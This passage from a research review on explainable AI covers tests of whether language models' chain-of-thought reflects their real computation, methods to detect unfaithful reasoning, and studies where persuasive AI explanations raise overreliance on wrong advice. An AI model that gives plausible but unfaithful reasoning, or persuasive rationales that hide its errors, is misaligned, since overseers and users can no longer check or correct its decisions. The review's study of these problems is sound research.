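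In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. To find what share of everybody has at least four, the model had correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%. This wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, even though the correct answer was slightly closer to 6%. In this case the model was clearly using the written reasoning.

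The team combined the results for each set of questions into a score. A score of 0 means the model always kept its original answer, and a higher score means its answers depended more on the text. The table shows five of the eight sets.

| Questions | Score when cut | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
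| Logic problems from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Having the full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra but less than 10% of the time on school science. Logic problems had the second-highest scores for the reasoning's influence, but accuracy on them rose by only one percentage point. On text continuation, the reasoning influenced the answers and made them worse.

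Where reasoning improved this model's answers, the meaning of the reasoning probably mattered. The researchers tested two other ways it might help. Writing more text gives the network more computation before it answers, but replacing the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths didn't raise accuracy. The choice of words might also encode useful information in a way people can't read, but accuracy stayed almost the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning.

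A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If the answer stays the same when the text is missing, the model didn't need the text, but the text may still be accurate, because the model may have gone through the same steps internally and then written them down. In the mistake test, the model could also correct the error in its next sentence, which would leave the answer unchanged even though the model had used the text.

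A newer method partly avoids this problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes making the network unlearn the content of a reasoning step and then checking whether its prediction changes. If the prediction changes, the network was relying on that content, whether or not it needed the written step.

### When the model needs the text

Lanham's team suspected that the model relied on its reasoning for algebra because it couldn't do the problems without it. To test this, they gave models of several sizes sums with two, four, eight or 16 numbers. Writing out the steps changed the answer less often for larger models and easier sums. On seven of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, a model with 13 billion parameters also changed its answer after reasoning more often than the model with 175 billion.

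In one example, the large model had to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. It wrote the sums of the four pairs, 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then the total, 492. If a model can't add eight numbers without writing steps, those four sums are part of the calculation, and anybody can check them. The same model could often add 264 and 964 without steps, so any steps it writes for that sum are weaker evidence of how it got the answer.

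The best argument for treating a chain of thought as informative is that a model sometimes needs it to reach its answer. A reader should first ask whether the model could have reached the answer without it. A capable model can probably decide a routine loan application without writing out its reasoning, so its stated reasons deserve little confidence. Its reasoning may be much more revealing if it has to reconcile three years of a company's accounts. The percentages from 2023 don't apply to current models, which are far more capable and write much longer reasoning, but the test is easy to repeat on any model. *Lie to Me* also concludes from such research that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured.

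In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. They regard the reasons a language model gives for a recommendation as plausible narratives rather than insight into how it works. They argue that the same process of predicting text produces both the recommendation and the reasons. That is a good reason not to assume the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful. The four sums in the addition problem also came from predicting text, and the model may still have needed them to reach its answer. The sceptical view is strongest for rationales written after the answer, which is the kind most users ask for.

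Some developers guarantee part of the link between the reasoning and the answer. In a method Lanham's team describes, the language model writes a short program and a computer runs it to produce the answer. For the loan, the program might refuse anyone with more than two late payments. The program is a faithful account of how the answer was computed, much as MYCIN's rules were, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program rather than another. *Lie to Me* notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which nobody can translate into code.

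### Comparing the text with the network

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests is conclusive, because they had no independent way to see how the model really reasoned. Suppose a model adds 47 and 28 by estimating the total in one part of the network and working out the last digit in another. If asked how it got the answer, it might describe carrying the one, because textbooks in its training data explain addition that way. The answer would be right and the explanation would describe a valid way to add, so only someone who traced the computation inside the network could tell that the model had used a different method.

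*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes using such comparisons to catch unfaithful reasoning, but working out the circuits is slow. Even in Gao and colleagues' small, sparse models, each circuit took about a day. A chain of thought may contain hundreds of steps, produced by an ordinary network that is much harder to trace.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied how language models judge sources of information, and whether any bias is already present before they start to write. The models responded to whether a source described its methods in a scientific style, but not to whether its statistics were possible. Four models scored sources with impossible statistics within 0.03 of sources with valid ones, whether step-by-step reasoning was switched on or off. Tests on the models' internal processing also showed that the bias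 was present before the reasoning began. The reasoning neither caused nor corrected the bias, so a reader could not find where it began by checking the written steps.

### What written explanations do to readers

A loan officer usually can't run any of these tests. She has only the text of the explanation, which is likely to impress her. Steyvers and others (2025) found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it gives them an explanation, as cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026).

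A more encouraging experiment by Martens and others used a language model to turn the output of other explanation methods into a story. General users found the story more convincing than the original output in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. The SHAP stories also tended to greatly improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but didn't affect whether they agreed with its decisions. Because the language model only rewrites an existing explanation, a developer can compare its story with the numbers it started from, which isn't possible when a language model explains its own decision.

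Marusich's team tested how written explanations affect decisions in a study of 320 people recruited online. They read a short description of a person and decided either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everybody saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which was right about two-thirds of the time for the students and about three-quarters of the time for income. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers told GPT-4o to make its prediction first and then explain it.

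The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44; researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). But people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Further analysis suggested that this didn't help because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

Marusich's team predicted that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't. Readers of the extremely persuasive text took longer to decide and relied on the AI less than readers of the milder versions did, and some of them seem to have found the text excessive. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when they saw persuasive text, but this difference could be due to chance.

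After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could discover when the AI was unreliable. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. Overreliance could therefore be worse in practice than in the experiment. But the participants had no expertise in the task, and a professional might have noticed more flaws in a bad explanation.

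### Screening health projects

A field experiment with real submissions addresses this last point. MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, had to decide which entries in its 2024 global health competition were good enough to advance. Lane's team recruited 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, to judge 48 entries. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, recommended passing or failing each one. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to work without AI, with only the recommendation, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it.

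Screeners with AI were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The AI's written reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern checkable facts. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment and make the reasons harder to check, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts were affected as much as everyone else.

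*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the original paper, called the version with reasons "particularly effective", especially on subjective criteria. It was referring to how often people followed the AI, and following the AI more often is an improvement only if the AI is right.

Later versions of the research assess the quality of the decisions and reach a different conclusion. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but the written reasons brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. According to a newer abstract that TECHNIS, a research group on intellectual property and innovation, published for a webinar in November 2026, bare recommendations improved decisions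 but recommendations with reasons did not. The two versions seem to differ on whether AI with reasons is better than no AI, but in both, adding reasons to a recommendation didn't help.

According to the newer abstract, the harm came mainly from recommendations to reject. Screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow these recommendations, so they rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have passed. In a news report on the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) explains that the reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against the AI. Screeners seem to have read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry themselves.

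Mouse movements offer some support for this. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen reasons for the recommendation. But people who already had doubts may have clicked more, so this doesn't prove that looking more closely made them disagree. The benchmark is also imperfect, because it was the opinion of an expert panel and nobody yet knows which of these projects would have succeeded.

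In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help, including explanations written by a language model. A report on the study (DHInsights, 2026) suggests that adding explanations to a recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations.

Designers have tried several ways to make readers more careful. Marusich's team cites an experiment by Bo and others in which a permanent disclaimer tended to help people rely on a language model when they should, while other measures reduced overreliance but slowed people down. Another approach is to have the model argue both sides. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites fact-checking research in which people became less likely to accept a language model's incorrect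 verdicts when it gave evidence both for and against each claim. A loan officer could likewise see the case for lending next to the case for refusing, and check the model's recommendation against them even if neither faithfully described how the model reached it.

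## Whether explanations improve decisions

Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 27% risk of default, mainly because of her three late payments. The loan officer knows that all three came in months when the applicant's employer had stopped paying its staff, and that she now works elsewhere. If the officer sees only the 27%, he can't tell how much the late payments raised it. If he also sees that they account for most of the figure, he has a reason to overrule the model. With another applicant, the explanation may point to a debt the officer had overlooked, which is a reason to follow the model.

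The main argument for showing explanations, generalised from such cases, is that users compare the model's reasons with what they know, so they follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice more often. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this hypothesis with factory workers and radiologists in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*.

The argument assumes that the officer knows something that bears on the case, reads the explanation, and draws the right conclusion from it. It also assumes that the explanation looks different when the model is wrong. If late payments top the list for correct and incorrect predictions alike, seeing them there won't help her tell the two apart.

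### Three baselines

Researchers can compare people who use an AI with explanations to people working alone, to people using the same AI without explanations, or to the AI working alone, and the same result can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an explained AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. The AI made people more accurate, which is augmentation, but together they did not achieve synergy, which requires beating both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither comparison shows whether the explanations helped, because people might have reached 74.6% with only the AI's predictions.

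The right baseline depends on the choice at hand. A bank considering whether to add explanations to its AI needs to compare loan officers who use the AI with explanations to those who use it without them. If the bank is considering whether to keep its loan officers, it needs to compare their AI-assisted decisions with those of the AI alone, unless the law requires a person to decide.

For decisions with two options, such as lending or refusing, a formula shows how these comparisons are related. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right predictions that the person follows, and b the share of its wrong predictions that she overrules. With only two options, overruling a wrong prediction always gives the right answer, so

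team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the team beats it only if 0.8a + 0.2b is more than 0.8, which is the same as

b > 4 × (1 − a)

The 4 comes from the four right predictions she sees for every wrong one. If she follows 95% of the right predictions, she has to overrule more than 20% of the wrong ones to beat the AI. If she follows 90%, she has to overrule more than 40%. If she follows 75% or fewer, she can't beat the AI even by catching every mistake. A more accurate AI makes this harder, because at 95% accuracy the 4 becomes 19.

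The formula also shows that an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anybody tell good advice from bad. Suppose it makes the officer agree with the AI 10 percentage points more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. If p is 0.8, she gains 8 points of accuracy from the right predictions and loses 2 from the wrong ones, for a net gain of 6. There is a net gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If she ends up agreeing with everything, the team is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. A gain over unexplained AI therefore supports the original argument only if a rises without a similar fall in b.

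### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot improve the expected performance of an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and prediction. This reasoner knows how often each combination of information goes with each outcome, and always makes the best decision on that basis. Because the software calculates the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, she could calculate it herself, so she can follow any strategy that uses the explanation without being given it. By the same logic, if she sees everything the model uses, the prediction doesn't improve her expected performance either.

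Real people can't work out everything that their information implies. Suppose someone has to decide whether 391 is prime, and an AI says it isn't because 391 = 17 × 23. The factors follow from the number itself, but seeing them saves most people a lot of work. The theorem allows explanations to help in this way, but it rules out their supplying new evidence about the case as long as the user can see the inputs. If the loan officer's screen leaves out an applicant's payment record, an explanation that mentions late payments gives her new evidence.

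The theorem also shows that an explanation can improve decisions by at most the gap between how well people decide now and how well an ideal reasoner would decide with the same information. Guo and colleagues suggest measuring this gap before designing the explanation. If people already use nearly all the information they have, a better explanation won't help much.

They applied this idea to an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people without explanations had achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's predictions, according to LIME, raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so most of the benefit of the real highlights may not have depended on which words they marked.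 Random highlights could have made people read more carefully, or made the AI look as if it had reasons. In the two experiments of this kind that Bansal and colleagues list, the AI was right at least 86% of the time and people alone at most 55%, so anything that increased agreement with the AI would have raised accuracy.

### Explanations that people can check

The factors of 391 are a useful explanation because anyone can multiply them to check them. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations produce synergy only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself, but if the AI draws the path, she can trace it in seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems whose solutions can take an enormous search to find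 but are quick to check, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match.

Even a mediocre AI can be valuable if people can check its answers. Suppose an AI finds a correct path through 60% of mazes, and a person working alone solves 70%. She checks each path the AI proposes, accepts those that work, and tries to solve the remaining mazes herself. If she solves 70% of those too, the team solves 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 88% of the mazes.

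An explanation may let people confirm an AI's answer but not refute it. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and shows a path, a valid path proves the answer right, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. In most tasks that researchers study, the explanation can't prove the answer right or wrong. For example, learning that late payments raised a loan applicant's estimated risk doesn't show whether she will default.

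Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier papers. They judge that explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five, and report that in all five, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, people also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's predictions and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

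The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. One of the five successes, a trivia quiz, also appears to be an experiment that Bansal and colleagues had listed as lacking synergy because the AI outplayed top trivia players.

Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to be verifiable to help. They think an explanation can also be useful in combination with other information. A note that a model is often wrong about self-employed people doesn't let the officer verify anything about a particular applicant, but it may lead her to give more weight to what she knows. The officer in the opening example also had a good reason to overrule the model without proof that the applicant would repay. The claim is therefore too strong as a strict rule, but it is much more plausible as a prediction about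 where explanations will help most. Fok and Weld also acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree.

### An even match

In the early experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so the two together had little room to do better than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested 1,626 people, recruited online, on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The researchers chose 50 reviews for each task so that the AI was right on 84%, close to the 87% and 85% that people had scored alone in a pilot. The third task used 20 questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Participants earned a bonus for each right answer and more for a high total, and on the reviews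 they couldn't reach the higher bonuses by always following the AI.

Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually LIME's highlighting of words that supported the answer. In the main experiment on beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). In the other two tasks, people with AI help also did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit.

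On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious and noticing a few made participants more careful.

Bansal and colleagues tried replacing LIME's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand, in case the problem was poor explanations. They also had the AI show the evidence for both answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

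Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the two review tasks and found that every kind of explanation had an effect between −2 and +1 percentage points. They also found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using, so their method would have predicted the disappointing result. They did this analysis after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence for the method than a prediction made beforehand would have been.

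The AI in these experiments is long out of date, but comparing explanations with a display of the AI's confidence is still a demanding test. Confidence is easy to display and already shows users when to be careful, so an explanation has to add something more.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues found much larger benefits with experts doing realistic work. At a Siemens factory, a whole shift of workers inspected pictures of electronic products for defects such as missing components. Each worker judged 200 images in up to 35 minutes, making 9,600 judgements overall. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI score from 0 (defective) to 100 (faultless). Some workers, chosen at random, also got a heatmap of where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either the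 AI's score alone or the score and a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective products (or X-rays with lesions) that people caught and the share of good products (or X-rays without lesions) that they passed. The table gives the average results. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| | Siemens: score only | Siemens: with heatmap | Siemens: AI alone | X-rays: score only | X-rays: with heatmap | X-rays: AI alone |
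|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right predictions followed (a) | 93.5% | 98.6% | – | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled (b) | 86.4% | 96.9% | – | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Ordinary accuracy (calculated) | 93.3% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% | 90.0% |

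The factory result fits the argument for explanations. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones than workers without heatmaps. Their median error rate was a fifth of the other group's, and 73.1% of them did better than the AI alone. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

The radiologists also improved, by 4.7 percentage points of balanced accuracy, but for a different reason. Their whole gain came from agreeing with the AI more often, which meant following more of its right predictions but overruling fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). Heatmaps led them to report fewer lesions that weren't there, but didn't help them find more real ones.

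The formula uses ordinary accuracy, which can be calculated from these percentages. The AI found 71.4% of the lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, so it must have correctly identified 93.0% of the healthy X-rays. With 50 X-rays, these rates are consistent with the AI finding five of seven lesions and correctly identifying 40 of 43 healthy images, so it was right on 45 of 50, or 90%. For the radiologists with heatmaps, the formula then gives 0.9 × 82.1% + 0.1 × 50.8% = 79.0%. The same reasoning suggests that the factory AI was right on 195 of 200 images.

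Radiologists with heatmaps narrowly beat the AI on balanced accuracy, but the AI beat them by 11 points on ordinary accuracy. The measures differ because balanced accuracy gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much total weight as the 43 without. The radiologists missed far fewer lesions than the AI but raised many more false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed lesion much worse than a false alarm could reasonably prefer the radiologists.

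The evidence that heatmaps encouraged people to follow correct predictions is much stronger than the evidence about overruling wrong ones. The AI made only about five mistakes in each experiment, so the rates for overruling them come from many people judging the same few images. With different mistakes, heatmaps might have helped the radiologists catch them or misled the factory workers.

Fok and Weld's theory could explain the difference. A factory worker can compare the spot marked by the heatmap with the faultless product and see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist still has to judge whether a shadow at the marked spot is a lesion. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, so they don't test the theory directly. Nobody in them worked without AI, so they also can't show how much the AI and its explanations together improved the experts' performance.

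### Deciding what to hand over

An explanation may also help people before they see any advice, by teaching them about their own limits. In the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts chose which cases to hand over to an AI without seeing its predictions. In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the asking prices of four apartments to within 10%. A randomly chosen group first saw SHAP charts of how features such as living space affected the AI's price predictions in general, but got no explanations for the four apartments.

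Agents overestimated their own success rate by an average of 43 percentage points without the charts and 29 points with them. The gap was smaller mainly because agents were less confident when they had the charts. They also handed over 54% of apartments instead of 41%. The average error across all apartments, whoever priced them, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

The agents benefited from the charts only when they could look at an apartment before deciding whether to delegate it. For some apartments, they had to decide before seeing any details, and the charts made no difference to their errors on the ones they kept. The charts therefore hadn't taught them to price apartments better. The agents seem to have become better at recognising which cases were too hard for them.

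In the second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Explanations raised accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. They also lowered people's confidence, by 6.5 percentage points on harder loans and 3.6 points on easier ones. Loans counted as harder if fewer than 70% of people in an earlier test had predicted them correctly. Explanations had these effects mainly when the AI's logic differed from the person's own.

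A loan officer who learns that the model gives great weight to something she had ignored may reasonably doubt her own judgement, but that doubt would be a mistake if the model had picked up a meaningless pattern. Part of the benefit came from delegating more to a better predictor. The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, compared with €184,000 for agents who had seen the charts. If agents had delegated only the apartments that the AI priced better, the average error would have fallen to about €92,000, so the agents and the AI together could have been more accurate than the AI alone, but they weren't.

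### The pooled evidence

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. Most meta-analyses on this subject use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) published the first meta-analysis devoted to explanations, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which covered only nine articles. Haag extended it to 27 articles containing 33 studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered AI help both with and without explanations. The same three researchers updated that work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find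 the papers, extract the results and analyse them.

| Meta-analysis | Compared with people alone | Compared with unexplained AI | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained AI is better | No effect found | – |
| Haag | Explained AI: 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | Explained AI: 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | Any AI: 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | – | Any AI: −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
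| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | Generative AI: 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | – | Generative AI: −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The figures are values of g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. People with AI do clearly better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The middle column isolates the effect of explanations and shows by far the smallest effect. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, Haag's 0.09 is a gain of less than one percentage point.

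Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear methods of assigning people to groups or from excluding participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the overall effect is 0.07 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

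Haag's estimate covers only classification tasks, and some of the groups without explanations saw the AI's confidence while others saw only its prediction. It is still the most relevant figure for a bank that already uses AI and is considering adding explanations, because each study directly compared AI with explanations to AI without them.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues addressed explanations less directly, by comparing the benefits of AI in experiments that included explanations with those in experiments that didn't. They found no significant difference. Guo and colleagues describe this work as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but it covered 106 experiments from 74 papers. The figure of 370 is the number of effect sizes, which is higher because one experiment can test several groups or measure several outcomes.

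The 2026 analysis seems to contradict this. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and augmentation was significantly greater when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But augmentation is the gain over people working alone, so it includes the effect of the AI's answers. Suppose one experiment uses an unexplained AI that raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, and another uses a stronger, explained AI that raises it from 60% to 75%. Augmentation is 10 points higher in the experiment with explanations, even if people would have reached 75% with the second AI's answers alone.

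Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish a cause. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the automated process may have introduced errors. The result is compatible with Haag's small effect, because the two use different baselines. Written explanations from generative AI may help more than older kinds did, but testing this requires experiments that give people the same answers with and without explanations.

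These averages combine very different results, as the factory and the beer reviews show. In the 2024 analysis, the relative strength of the person and the AI mattered far more than explanations did. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

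## Whether explanations produce warranted trust

Explanations produce warranted trust only if they raise trust in the predictions that deserve it and not in the others. Many researchers measure only whether trust goes up, but an increase could be helpful or harmful.

### Two loan officers

Users trust and rely on a system, but trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call a model trustworthy for a given purpose if it can do what people count on it to do. People may trust an unreliable model heavily or fail to trust a reliable one.

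Suppose the bank's model is right about 90% of salaried applicants but only 50% of self-employed applicants. Maya handles the salaried applicants and Tom handles the same number of self-employed ones. The bank asks each of them how likely the model is to be right about their applicants, then asks again after adding an explanation. It tries two explanation designs.

| | Model's accuracy | Trust before | Trust with design A | Trust with design B |
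|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (salaried) | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Tom (self-employed) | 50% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Both designs raise average trust by 10 percentage points. Design A helps because both officers now know how accurate the model is for their applicants. Design B does harm because Tom now expects 80% accuracy from a model that does no better than chance on his applicants, while Maya still underrates it. Average trust and average accuracy are both 70% under either design, so comparing them wouldn't show the bank this difference. It has to compare trust with accuracy for each kind of case.

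### Trust for the right reason

Trust can match a model's accuracy by luck. If the model is 90% accurate, Maya's trust might rise to 90% because the new software looks expensive. Her trust would match the model's accuracy, but it would stay at 90% if the model stopped working. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, but a good interface doesn't improve the model's predictions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also defines warranted trust by its cause, and notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted in this sense. Maya can decide well today if her trust matches the model's accuracy, but its cause determines whether it will adjust when the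 model changes.

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, changing how good the model is, and measuring trust again. For example, the bank could shuffle the model's predictions among applicants in a trial. If Maya's trust stayed at 90%, it didn't depend on the quality of the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues used the same logic when they scrambled a network to see whether its heatmaps changed. But this test shows only whether trust responds to quality, not whether it is at the right level. If Maya's trust fell from 90% to 80% when the predictions became worthless, it would still be far too high.

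A model's quality can affect trust through its results or its reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on results extrinsic. It might come from a long record of correct predictions or from an expert's assessment of the model. Trust based on reasoning is intrinsic, and it requires the user to understand how the model actually reached its prediction and to find that the process matches her own idea of good reasoning.

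These requirements limit when explanations can produce intrinsic trust. A layperson who reads a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease gains no intrinsic trust, however clear the tree is, because she doesn't know which symptoms should matter. An unfaithful explanation can't produce intrinsic trust either, because the user would be approving of reasoning the model didn't use.

Extrinsic trust doesn't require an explanation, but an explanation can add to a good record by showing which cases a model is likely to get right. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups than for others. Suppose it is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. An officer who knows only the overall figure should ignore the model. If an explanation reveals the pattern, she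 can follow the model for salaried applicants and do the opposite of what it recommends for self-employed ones. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

An explanation can therefore succeed by making people trust a model less. Atf and Lewis quote a later paper in which Rudin and others write that readable models may create distrust as well as trust, and that they let users work out which is right.

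In a separate essay, Atf and Lewis argue that explanation and trust are in tension, because an explanation encourages the user to check the AI, whereas full trust means not checking it all the time. A user can't do both for the same decision, but she can check the AI at first and trust it later. For example, an officer might study the explanations for her first hundred salaried applicants, find the reasons sound and the predictions right, and then check only unusual cases.

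### What 90 studies found

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 would mean the two have no linear relationship, and 1 would mean they rise exactly in step. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes with variation in explainability (0.196² = 0.038). Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in their results section, and "weak" fits the scale they use.

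Other factors account for the remaining 96%. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner in which residents of a Vienna district helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Participants valued the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated the figures, but the explanation didn't noticeably change their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed that researchers, rather than a company, had built it.

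The narrow confidence interval is for the average correlation across studies. About 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Based on the published figures, the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and almost 0.4 in another.

Of the 90 studies, 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so they recorded what people said about their trust and not whether they followed the AI. Some survey research also measures explainability by asking people about it. Shin and others, for example, studied how people's perceptions of an algorithm's explainability related to their trust in it.

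A correlation between two such ratings doesn't show that adding an explanation raises trust. Suppose a group of loan applicants use the same software and see the same type of explanation. Those who got their loans may be in a good mood and rate both the explanation and their trust highly, while those who didn't may rate both poorly. The ratings would be correlated even if removing the explanation would have left everyone's trust unchanged. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen group and not to the others. The meta-analysis doesn't report a separate result for such experiments.

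The correlation also doesn't separate warranted from unwarranted trust. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", presenting selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. Their definition of trust includes trust produced either way, so a developer who hid a model's failures could add to the correlation as much as one who disclosed them.

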